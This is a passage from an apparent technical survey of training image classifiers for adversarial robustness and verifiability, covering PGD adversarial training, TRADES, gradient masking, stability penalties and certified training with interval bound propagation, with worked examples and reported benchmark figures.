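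This inequality would be a certificate if training computed E(x) exactly. But finding the worst δ is as hard as finding the worst adversarial example, so Qin and colleagues searched for it with a few gradient steps, and their estimate of E(x) may be too low.

The search needs few steps because the penalty keeps the loss nearly straight. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Qin and colleagues needed only two steps, compared with 30 for their adversarial training. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processors. At ε = 4/255, the network trained with the penalty kept 47.0% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. At 16/255, both methods kept only about 6%, though Qin and colleagues noted that changes of this size are plainly visible.

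### Penalising the layers themselves

A spectral-norm penalty doesn't use the training inputs at all. The spectral norm σ(W) of a layer's weight matrix W is the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen any vector, which makes it the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of that layer. A typical penalty is

ℓ(x) + λ·(σ(W1)² + σ(W2)² + …),

with one term for each layer. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, groups it with other controls on the weights, such as clipping them to a fixed range.

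The product of the norms limits the slope for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. This is an advantage over the other penalties, but the product has the slack described earlier, and training can lower it just by shrinking all the weights, which also shrinks the margins. Curvature has a similar layer-by-layer limit. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) limits the curvature of a network whose layers all have Lipschitz constants of at most 1 by a sum of the layers' own curvature limits, so training can penalise that sum.

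### Adversarial training

Adversarial training drops the indirect measures and trains on the bad inputs themselves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated it as a min-max problem:

minimise over the weights: the average over training examples of [max over δ of ℓ(x + δ)]

The inner problem is to attack the current network, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the attack does less damage. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the attack. For an ℓ∞ perturbation set, PGD works as follows.

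1. Start at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every input value by a fixed amount α, up or down according to the sign of its slope.
4. Pull any value that has left the perturbation set back to its edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Training then updates the weights on the final perturbed input as if it were an ordinary example with the original label. On the tiny network from before, around (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, one run of the attack goes like this:

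| Step | Input | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | (0.52, 0.47) | 1.46 |
| 1 | (0.47, 0.42) | 1.31 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.40) | 1.22 |
| 3 | (0.40, 0.40) | 1.20 |

In step 2 the second value would have dropped to 0.37, so the attack reset it to 0.40. The run ended at the corner where the earlier case analysis found the true minimum.

Danskin's theorem justifies the weight update when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neither condition holds for a ReLU network under PGD, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in training. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They added that isolated points with higher loss might still exist.

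Their MNIST network, trained with 40 PGD steps at ε = 0.3 (where pixels run from 0 to 1), was 98.8% accurate on clean images and 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack they tried. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven steps at ε = 8/255, was 87.3% accurate on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. Qin and colleagues later reduced the published network's accuracy to 44.54% with a stronger attack.

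Network size strongly affected whether adversarial training worked. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some predicted the same class for every input, even though the same architecture worked well with ordinary training. A decision boundary that has to avoid a whole box around each example is more complicated than one that only has to separate the examples.

Adversarial training minimizes an underestimate of the worst-case loss, because PGD finds only a lower bound on the inner maximum in the min-max formula. A low training loss would be a guarantee if that maximum were exact, but otherwise a proof needs an upper bound.

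### TRADES: separating accuracy from distance to the boundary

Adversarial training mixes two kinds of failure. An input may be on the wrong side of the decision boundary to begin with, or it may be on the right side but so close that a small change carries it across. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues separated the two in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019):

robust error = natural error + boundary error

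Natural error is the share of unchanged inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that have a differently classified point in their perturbation set. Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each:

ℓ(x) + β·max over x′ of KL(p(x), p(x′))

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities at x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two such lists differ. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) explains that a few PGD steps find x′. The KL term doesn't involve the correct label, so it rewards the network for giving nearly the same answer throughout the perturbation set even if that answer is wrong. This pushes the decision boundary away from the data. A larger β gives the KL term more weight relative to clean accuracy. TRADES won the final round of a public robustness contest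 at the 2018 NeurIPS conference.

Qin and colleagues used each of the main methods to train the same CIFAR-10 architecture, with a smooth unit in place of the ReLU, and ran the same attacks on all the trained models at ε = 8/255. The strongest attack targeted each wrong class in turn.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Weaker attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |
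| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 50.53% |
| Curvature penalty | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% |
| Local-linearity penalty | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the weaker attack and third under the strongest. The local-linearity penalty's two-point lead calls for some caution because the penalty is Qin and colleagues' own method. The eight-point drop for adversarial training is harder to dismiss, and they suggest that the training may have made some of the network's weak points harder for gradient-based search to find.

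### When a small gradient hides a steep change

Researchers call it gradient masking, or gradient obfuscation, when an attack that follows gradients fails even though adversarial examples exist. In the one-input example, the slope at x = 0 is zero, so PGD started there never moves. A random start lands on the steep part, between 0.05 and 0.1, one time in four, so twenty restarts would almost certainly find an adversarial example. With thousands of inputs, the steep region may be a tiny fraction of the perturbation set, and restarts then help much less. An exact verifier would find the negative margin at 0.1 without depending on a random start.

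Gradient masking can arise by accident. Ross and Doshi-Velez examined defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on its own softened probabilities. On two of their three datasets, the distilled networks' gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so FGSM returned the original images unchanged. The apparent robustness disappeared when they attacked the networks with adversarial examples generated on another network.

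Training against a weak attack can also cause it. Qin and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and then applied their strongest attack:

| PGD steps in training | Accuracy under strongest attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 84.42% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 83.67% |
| 4 | 45.91% | 87.70% |
| 8 | 46.03% | 87.20% |
| 16 | 46.14% | 86.78% |

The measure E(x) was around 10 for the networks trained with one or two attack steps, and around 0.1 for the others. Training can lower the loss that a one-step attack finds by making the network flat, or by making it so jagged that a single step fails to find a point of high loss. Training with one or two steps produced jagged networks. When Qin and colleagues trained with the local-linearity penalty instead, still using two steps, accuracy under the strongest attack was 44.50%.

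One-step training takes so much less compute that researchers keep trying to make it reliable. It typically fails through catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness collapses during training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a linearity penalty to counter this. The problem persists. Without a guard that monitors training, the fast method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) collapsed in half of its runs on CIFAR-10. With the guard, none of four runs collapsed, and their average accuracy was 50.45% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

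Researchers can check for masking by running further attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked their wide network with 100 PGD steps instead of 20, and accuracy fell only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They also used an attack that needs no gradients, which left accuracy at 44.5%. One would expect this attack to do more damage than PGD on a masked network, but it did less. Such results make masking less likely, but they cannot rule it out because they come only from attacks.

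Even without masking, the training objective covers only the perturbation sets of the training examples. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network stayed accurate for every ε up to the 0.3 used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that, where the objective did not require smoothness.

### The best empirical result so far

Researchers usually compare these methods on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard's 98 entries for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Their average empirical robust accuracy was 53.44%. The best entry had 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. In the terms of TRADES, its natural error is 6.4% and its boundary error is at least 18.3%.

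Most of that result comes from adversarial training on a very large scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used the TRADES loss with ten PGD steps and 300 million synthetic images, where CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images. Their network reached about 74%. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first.)

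*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modifies an already robust network after training by inserting an operation before each nonlinear unit. The operation replaces an incoming value with its average over the training data if the value is within a set distance of that average, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and left clean accuracy nearly the same.

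The operation has zero gradient near the average, and gradient attacks are least reliable where the gradient is zero, although AutoAttack includes one attack that doesn't use gradients. The operation also jumps at the edge of the flattened range. A function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the margin certificates from the previous section don't apply to a network whose scores jump in this way. The highest score on the leaderboard is therefore not evidence that a function is smooth or easy to verify.

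### Does training for one kind of robustness give another?

The methods so far aim at slightly different properties, and it isn't obvious that success at one carries over to the rest. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared four definitions, each over the perturbation set of an input:

- Classification robustness: the predicted class stays correct. This is local robustness.
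- Strong classification robustness: the correct class keeps a probability of at least 0.52.
- Standard robustness: no output moves by more than a fixed amount δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: no output moves by more than L times the change in the input.

Classification robustness has no useful gradient, because the predicted class changes in jumps, so it can't be used directly as a loss. For each of the other three properties, Casadio and colleagues added a penalty for violations that PGD found. They trained small networks with 30 hidden neurons on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. They then ran Marabou, an exact verifier, on 200 test images. The table shows the share of images for which each property held.

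| Property checked | Ordinary training | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Standard | 0.5% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 100.0% |
| Lipschitz | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training for Lipschitz robustness gave the best results on the other two properties but failed completely on Lipschitz robustness itself. Results on a set of German traffic signs were similar, with 97.0% for standard robustness but only 4.5% for classification. Casadio and colleagues conclude that one should train for a stronger property than the one to be verified. In separate experiments with somewhat larger networks, Lipschitz training also did better than standard training under PGD attacks. Random tests could not distinguish the networks, because at least 98% of random perturbations satisfied the standard and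 strong classification properties.

The last column shows that a network can be provably stable around every test image (100%) but provably right around only 34% of them. One reason is that the correct class's output can move by less than 10 and still fall below another class's output if the margin was small. Another is that an image that the network misclassifies from the start can satisfy standard robustness but never classification robustness.

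The advice to train for the stronger property needs qualifying, because part of the advantage may come from a stricter target. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, Lipschitz robustness allows each output to move by at most 1, while standard robustness allowed 10. A network trained for standard robustness with δ = 1 might have done as well.

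## Can training make exact verification faster?

Adversarial training can produce a network that withstands strong attacks but is hard for an exact verifier to check. Xiao and colleagues started by training a small MNIST classifier against PGD with ε = 0.1, and it kept 95.04% accuracy under a 40-step attack. With up to an hour per image, an exact verifier proved the network correct and locally robust on only 19 of 100 test images.

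They changed the training step by step, and after each change they ran the verifier on all 10,000 test images with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Unstable neurons per image | Average solving time | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 19.00% |
| + ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 99.00% | 505 | 22.0 s | 82.17% |
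| + small weights set to zero | 98.99% | 503 | 11.7 s | 89.13% |
| + little-used ReLUs removed | 98.94% | 278 | 6.4 s | 91.58% |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 101 | 0.5 s | 94.33% |

The verifier turns each question into a mixed-integer linear programme, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each neuron's weighted sum becomes an equation. Each unstable neuron also gets a 0-or-1 variable that represents whether it is off or on, and a general-purpose solver searches these cases by branch and bound.

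### Why sparse weights help

A network has sparse weights if most of them are zero. The ℓ1 penalty adds a small multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training loss, which pushes many weights towards zero. Xiao and colleagues then set every weight smaller than 0.001 in absolute value to exactly zero.

Each zero weight removes a term from the solver's equations. Smaller weights also narrow the range of each neuron's input. If every input value can change by up to ε, the input to a first-layer neuron can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For a1 = x1 − x2 in the tiny network, with ε = 0.1, that is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 in either direction. A narrower range is less likely to include zero, so the neuron is more likely to be stable.

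The table separates these two effects fairly well. The ℓ1 penalty removed two thirds of the unstable neurons. Setting the small weights to zero removed almost none but still halved the solving time. Together, the two steps reduced clean accuracy by 0.18 points.

Xiao and colleagues next removed ReLUs that rarely switch. They replaced a ReLU with zero if it was on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and let its input pass through unchanged if it was off for fewer than 10%.

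### A penalty on unstable neurons

A natural next step is to penalise the number of unstable neurons directly, but a count changes in jumps and gives training no useful gradient. Xiao and colleagues used a smooth substitute. For a neuron whose input has lower limit l and upper limit u over the perturbation set, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + u·l).

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The penalty falls as the product u·l rises. This product is positive when both limits have the same sign, which means the neuron is stable.

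In the tiny network at (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.1, the input a1 ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. The product of these bounds is −0.04 and the penalty is −0.744. Lowering the neuron's bias by 0.3, which earlier removed the case split and made the interval bound exact, changes the range to −0.5 to −0.1. The product rises to 0.05 and the penalty falls to −0.782. For neurons far from stable, such as one with a range of −3 to 3, the penalty's slope is almost zero, so it mainly affects neurons that are already close to stable.

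Training needs the bounds u and l for every neuron at every step, and Xiao and colleagues computed them with interval arithmetic. The resulting ranges can be too wide but never too narrow, so the penalty covers every unstable neuron and also some stable ones. They reduced this error by merging neurons that are always on into the next layer. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, the neurons x + 2 and 2 − x are both always on. Interval arithmetic puts their sum between 3 and 5, but merging them first cancels the x and gives exactly 4.

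The stability penalty made solving 13 times faster at ε = 0.1, 8 times faster at 0.2 and 4 times faster at 0.3. Clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point in each case. These speedups exclude the verifier's setup time, which was 4 to 10 seconds per problem. With setup included, the speedup falls to about 2.4 to 3 times.

With the penalty, the verifier finished on nearly every image and so produced more proofs, but the extra proofs do not mean that the network became more robust. At ε = 0.1, proofs and counterexamples together put true robust accuracy between 91.58% and 94.45% before the penalty, and between 94.33% and 94.38% after it.

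### CIFAR-10 is harder

The gains were less clear on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| | Without stability penalty | With stability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 50.69% | 40.45% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 31.28% | 26.78% |
| Certified accuracy | 7.09% | 20.27% |
| Unstable neurons per image | 666 | 54 |
| Average solving time | 82.9 s | 22.3 s |

Certified accuracy nearly tripled, but clean accuracy fell by ten points. The verifier's counterexamples show that the second network's true robust accuracy is at most 22.74%, while the first network's could be as high as 31.28%. The penalty may therefore have made the network easier to verify but less robust. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons. At ε = 2/255, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raised certified accuracy by only 0.4 points.

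A larger network did not improve certified accuracy either. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a network with more layers had higher accuracy under PGD attack than the small one (93.25% compared with 92.05%) but lower certified accuracy (59.60% compared with 80.68%).

### Training neurons to behave consistently

The stability penalty depends on limits computed for one value of ε, and those limits change with ε. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the limits with a search for inputs that make neurons switch, which is run for each training input x.

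1. Pick a random point x′ in the perturbation set.
2. For each hidden layer, compare the list of ReLU inputs at x with the list at x′, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Compare the outputs using the KL divergence, as TRADES does.
3. Move x′ in small steps, as in PGD, to make the network's behaviour at the two points as different as possible.
4. Update the weights to classify x correctly and to make the behaviour at x and x′ more alike.

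Small layers get more weight, because constraining a large middle layer could cost more accuracy.

Cosine similarity measures switching only roughly. The lists (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1) have a similarity of 0.998, even though the second neuron has switched off. The search can also miss points where neurons switch. Neither flaw can produce a false proof, because an exact verifier still checks the finished network.

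Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks with four methods at ε = 2/255, choosing settings that gave similar clean accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN on 200 test images with a limit of 180 seconds per image. The last four columns show how many images were proved robust.

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD training | TRADES | Stability penalty | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165,000 | 69.0–69.8% | 79 | 77 | 89 | 92 |
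| 338,000 | 74.0–74.7% | 57 | 70 | 83 | 91 |
| 2.5 million | 77.0–78.0% | 2 | 11 | 5 | 51 |

On the smallest network, α,β-CROWN verified only three more images with consistency training than with the stability penalty. On the largest, consistency training made 80.1% of the neurons stable, compared with 21.9% under the stability penalty, and the average time per image fell from 122 to 95 seconds. But clean accuracy was about seven points lower than with ordinary training. When Liu and colleagues allowed a loss of only about one point, α,β-CROWN verified just two images.

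Average times can be misleading here, because verifiers finish quickly on fragile networks. An ordinary network with 165,000 parameters took 49.6 seconds per image, less than some of the robust networks, because attacks soon found counterexamples. The average was 178.4 seconds, close to the time limit, when images with counterexamples were excluded.

More stable neurons do not always lead to more proofs. In a test on 50 images, raising the weight on consistency from 3 to 9 increased the share of stable neurons from 60.9% to 74.3% and halved the average time. But clean accuracy fell from 70% to 66%, and the number of proofs dropped from 17 to 16.

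The MNIST comparison with the stability penalty needs some caution. At ε = 0.3, α,β-CROWN proved 7.0% of images for Liu and colleagues' stability-penalty network and 60.1% for their consistency network. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues had reached 80.68% using the penalty, with the same layer sizes and time limit and an older verifier. A likely reason for the lower 7.0% figure is that Liu and colleagues used the penalty without the weight sparsity that contributed much of the 2018 result.

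The two methods also work well together. On an MNIST network with two million parameters at ε = 0.2, α,β-CROWN proved 1.5% of images robust after training with the stability penalty, 46.3% after consistency training and 88.5% after both. Clean accuracy was half a percentage point lower with both than with the stability penalty alone.

### Do the gains depend on the verifier?

Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of this question in *Training for Verification*, using 18 training variants, three network designs and three leading verifiers from the 2022 competition. They noticed that 89% of that competition's problems took under 30 seconds to solve, nearly all of them through coarse bounds or a quick attack. Neuron stability matters little on such problems because the verifier hardly needs to split any neurons. They therefore chose values of ε at which roughly as many properties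 held as failed.

Besides the stability penalty, two other methods change the network directly during training. Bias shaping finds unstable neurons whose ranges only just cross zero and shifts their biases until they no longer do. For example, a neuron with the range −0.2 to 2.2 needs a shift of 0.2 to be always on. Stable pruning removes neurons that are almost always off. Further training can recover some of the accuracy lost to either change.

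The stability penalty usually did best when clean accuracy had to stay the same. It raised the share of stable neurons by 26 percentage points in a two-layer MNIST network and by 55 points in a six-layer one. The number of solved problems rose by up to 5.9 times, depending on the network and the verifier. The verifier MN-BaB could already solve all 50 problems on the two-layer network without the penalty, but the penalty made it 14 times faster. Giving up about one percentage point of accuracy increased the speedup to more than 30 times.

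The CIFAR-10 network gained much less, because most of its neurons were already stable. The most precise method of estimating the neurons' ranges made training with the stability penalty more than five times slower. On MNIST, interval arithmetic was often good enough, and it takes little computation.

### Changing a network after training

People who already have a trained network may prefer to adjust it rather than train it again. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, make its weights sparser one layer at a time. For each layer, they minimise the sum of the absolute weights and biases under three conditions, which must hold for every image in a validation set:

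- every neuron stays on or off as it was before;
- no output of the layer changes by more than a fixed amount;
- the network still predicts the same class.

Once the on-or-off states are fixed for each image, all of these conditions are linear, so a standard solver can find the best weights.

Baninajjar and colleagues report that verifiers could prove robustness for up to 76 times as many MNIST images as before, and for up to 24 and 34 times as many samples in two medical tasks, detecting epileptic seizures and irregular heartbeats. The 76-fold increase started from a very low baseline. The MNIST test set had 200 images, so the verifier must have proved robustness for at most two of them before.

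The conditions cover only the validation images, not the perturbation sets around them, so a verifier still has to prove local robustness, despite the "hard robustness guarantees" in the title. As Liu and colleagues point out, the method may also be hard to scale, because the solver has to handle conditions for every neuron on every validation image.

### Weights of one sign

Interval arithmetic was inexact on the tiny network because it treated two related hidden values as independent. In *T4V*, Lin, Ivanov and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this kind of error by training weights to have the same sign. They proved that if all the weights within each layer share a sign, carrying intervals through a series of linear layers is as exact as multiplying the layers together first.

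One of their examples shows how mixed signs cause error. Let x1 and x2 each lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and let a first layer compute s = x1 + x2 and t = 3·x1 + 3·x2. The output 5s − 3t simplifies to −4·x1 − 4·x2, which lies between −0.08 and 0.08, but computing intervals layer by layer gives −0.28 to 0.28. If the output is 5s + 3t instead, both calculations give the same range.

Lin and colleagues penalised negative weights nine times as heavily as positive ones, and nearly all the negative weights shrank to almost zero. Forcing every weight to be positive would be too restrictive for images, since brightening a pixel could then never lower any class's score. On two-layer MNIST networks, the penalty raised the share of correctly classified images on which the verifier finished within a minute to as much as 90%, usually with some loss of accuracy. With five layers, the results varied widely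 between training runs.

Some of this improvement may come from smaller weights rather than from their signs. The penalty also shrinks positive weights, and smaller weights narrow every neuron's range. A comparison with an equal penalty on positive and negative weights would show how much the signs contribute.

### Leaving the network alone

All of these methods change the network, but a verifier can instead look for additional stable neurons without changing it. A neuron that is unstable over the whole perturbation set may become stable once the verifier fixes another neuron as on or off, because each case covers fewer inputs.

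VeriStable, a verifier described in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024), looks for stable neurons, which are always on or always off, as it searches. It picks unstable neurons whose limits are close to zero and computes tighter limits for them with a linear solver. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron's range shrinks from between −0.16 and 0.9 to between 0 and 0.9, so the neuron is always on and the verifier never has to split it. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), each ReLU stabilised in this way halves the maximum number of cases left to search.

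Duong and colleagues tested VeriStable on 51 hard MNIST problems with a limit of 15 minutes each. NeuralSAT, the verifier they built on, solved 4. Adding a search for stable neurons raised this only to 6, and searching many cases in parallel instead raised it to 14. Doing both raised it to 38, and adding occasional restarts raised it to 48. α,β-CROWN solved 40, but the benchmark was unfavourable to it because Duong and colleagues had removed every problem that it or MN-BaB could solve within 200 seconds. On the five standard benchmarks they took from the 2022 competition, VeriStable and α,β-CROWN each proved 392 properties.

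This approach does not reduce accuracy, and the proof applies to the original network. But it cannot make a fragile network robust, and the search requires a lot of computation if thousands of neurons are unstable at the start. The two approaches can be combined, because training a network for stability also reduces the computation such a verifier needs.

### Do the training gains persist with modern verifiers?

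Better verifiers have reduced the need for special training on easy problems. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues' verifier proved their adversarially trained MNIST network robust on 19% of images at ε = 0.1. In Liu and colleagues' tests, α,β-CROWN proved 95.0% for a network with the same layer sizes and ordinary PGD training, in an average of 4.7 seconds. Liu and colleagues trained their network for ε = 0.3, which probably made ε = 0.1 easier, so the networks are not quite comparable.

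Special training still helps when the perturbations or the networks are larger. For the same small network at ε = 0.3, α,β-CROWN proved 35.5% of images after PGD training and 60.1% after consistency training. For the network with two million parameters at ε = 0.2, the figures were 0.2% and 46.3%. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that the best tools still branch on whether unstable ReLUs are on or off, which is still why such training helps. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition with networks from three training methods, two of them meant to ease verification, and a short time limit to encourage fast proofs.

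CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 remains difficult for this approach. With a modern verifier and a sample of 200 images, Liu and colleagues' best network reached only 7.5% after consistency training alone, and 14.0% when they added the stability penalty. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues' 20.27% was already lower than a result they cite from Matthew Mirman and colleagues, who had certified 35.2% on a sample of 500 images at a slightly smaller ε, with a clean accuracy of 54.2%. Mirman's group had trained the network directly on the output ranges that a bounding method computes.

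## Can a network be trained on the verifier's own bound?

Mirman's group could train on output ranges because a bounding method is ordinary arithmetic on the network's weights. The resulting bound therefore has a gradient, which training can use to raise the lower limit on the margin. This method, called certified training, minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimises an underestimate of it.

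With two classes and a margin of m, the usual training loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). For the tiny network at (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.1, the margin is 1.5 at the unchanged input, so the clean loss is 0.201. The smallest margin in the perturbation set is 1.2, so the true worst-case loss is 0.263. Interval arithmetic guarantees a margin of only 1.0, which gives a loss of 0.313. Certified training with intervals lowers this last loss. If it is below log 2 (about 0.693), the lower limit on the margin is positive, so the training step has also proved the network locally robust at that example, though test images still need their own proofs.

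### Training on linear bounds

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained deep networks on a tighter bound than intervals give. Suppose the input a of an unstable ReLU lies between l and u. They let its output h take any value with

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h ≤ u·(a − l)/(u − l).

On a graph, these limits form a triangle around the two straight pieces of the ReLU. Finding the smallest margin then means solving a linear programme, but doing this for every image and every wrong class at every training step would take far too long.

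They avoided this by using duality, which we can illustrate on the tiny network. On the perturbation set, h2 equals 2·x1 + x2 and a1 equals x1 − x2, so for any number p

margin = [2·x1 + x2 − p·(x1 − x2)] + [p·a1 − ReLU(a1)].

The terms with p cancel. If we minimise each bracket separately, ignoring that a1 depends on x1 and x2, the two minima add up to a safe lower limit on the margin.

| p | Minimum of first bracket | Minimum of second bracket | Lower limit on margin |
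|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

A poor choice of p loosens the limit but never makes it false. Setting p = 0 gives 1.0, the same as interval arithmetic, and p = 0.5 gives 1.1, the best the triangle allows but still below the true 1.2. Wong and Kolter set p to u/(u − l) for each unstable neuron, which is 0.5 here. They showed that with this choice, one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network gives the limit.

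The method also needs l and u for every hidden neuron. Computing them takes an extra pass for every input value and another for every unstable neuron. Training a small MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics card, a hundred to a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training. The network had 98.20% clean accuracy and 94.18% certified accuracy at ε = 0.1. The same bound proved nothing about an ordinarily trained network with the same layers. On Fashion-MNIST, certified accuracy reached 65.47%, but training on the bound lowered clean accuracy from 90.64% to 78.27%.

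### Learning the bound

Any p gives a safe limit, so an approximate method can choose it. A poor choice may make the proof fail, but it cannot make the proof wrong. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) uses a second neural network to predict the numbers that play the role of p from the classifier's hidden values for an image. The two networks train together, the second to tighten the bound and the classifier to make the bounded loss small.

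This matched Wong and Kolter's MNIST result in six minutes, on a slightly faster graphics card. On CIFAR-10, it also reached a certified accuracy of 26.67% at ε = 0.03 and a clean accuracy of 48.64%.

Dvijotham and colleagues compared their learned verifiers with a "constant verifier" that always predicts zero, which amounts to plain interval arithmetic. This baseline turned out to matter more than the method itself. It needed no second network, and training with it gave almost the same certified accuracy: 95.00% on MNIST, compared with 95.56% for the best learned verifier, and 27.79% on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.21%.

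### Training on plain intervals

Several of the same researchers then dropped the second network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, described each layer's range by its centre μ and its radius r, half the distance between the limits. A layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

μ′ = W·μ + b and r′ = |W|·r,

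where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The centre moves as an ordinary input would. The radius can only add up, because each input is free to move in whichever direction does the most damage. In the tiny network, a1 has a centre of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and a radius of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. For a ReLU, the method goes back to the limits μ − r and μ + r and applies the ReLU to both.

The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two runs of the network. For a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval bound propagation (IBP), 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method.

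With more than two classes, Gowal and colleagues apply the usual loss to a pessimistic list of scores, using the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class. They also merge the final layer with the subtraction that gives the margin. If the correct class scores 3h and a rival scores 2h, with h between 0 and 1, limiting each score separately guarantees only that the margin is at least −2. Merging first gives a margin of h, which is at least 0.

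IBP works badly if training uses the full ε from the start. Suppose each neuron has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1 at random. The positive and negative terms in the centre mostly cancel, so the centre stays about the same size from layer to layer, but the radius can grow tenfold each time. After a few layers the range is so wide that it says nothing about the image, and an easy way to reduce the loss is to shrink the weights until every image gets nearly the same scores. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly. They also mix in the clean loss:

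κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × IBP loss,

with κ falling from 1 to 0.5 during training. On the tiny network, κ = 0.5 gives 0.257. That is below the true worst-case loss of 0.263, so the mixture is no longer an upper bound, although the IBP part still is. Training with a larger ε than the one used for testing often helped as well. Their best MNIST network for ε = 0.3 had trained with 0.4.

The table compares IBP with the faster linear-bound method, using networks that Gowal and colleagues trained with each. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, which they computed with an exact verifier limited to ten minutes per image.

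| Benchmark | Linear bounds | IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 98.9%, 97.0% | 98.9%, 97.8% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 86.5%, 73.1% | 98.3%, 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 64.0%, 50.0% | 70.2%, 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 29.0%, 20.8% | 49.5%, 32.0% |

IBP, the looser bound, did much better at large ε. Part of its lead may come from network size, since it could train a network of 17 million parameters, which the linear method could not. At ε = 2/255, the linear method's developers had published a network with 53.9% certified accuracy, better than either one in the table. IBP also produced the first useful guarantee on ImageNet, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, though accuracy was low, at 16.0% clean and 6.1% certified for ε = 1/255.

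Networks trained with IBP are also very easy to verify. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, interval arithmetic alone proved 31.6% of the images, and the exact verifier raised this only to 32.0%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the figures were 91.8% and 92.0%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the exact verifier raised the share of images proved from 44.1% to 50.0%.

### Mixing bounds and attacks

Most later methods build on IBP to make the training loss less pessimistic. Three have been especially influential, and the tiny network illustrates how each works.

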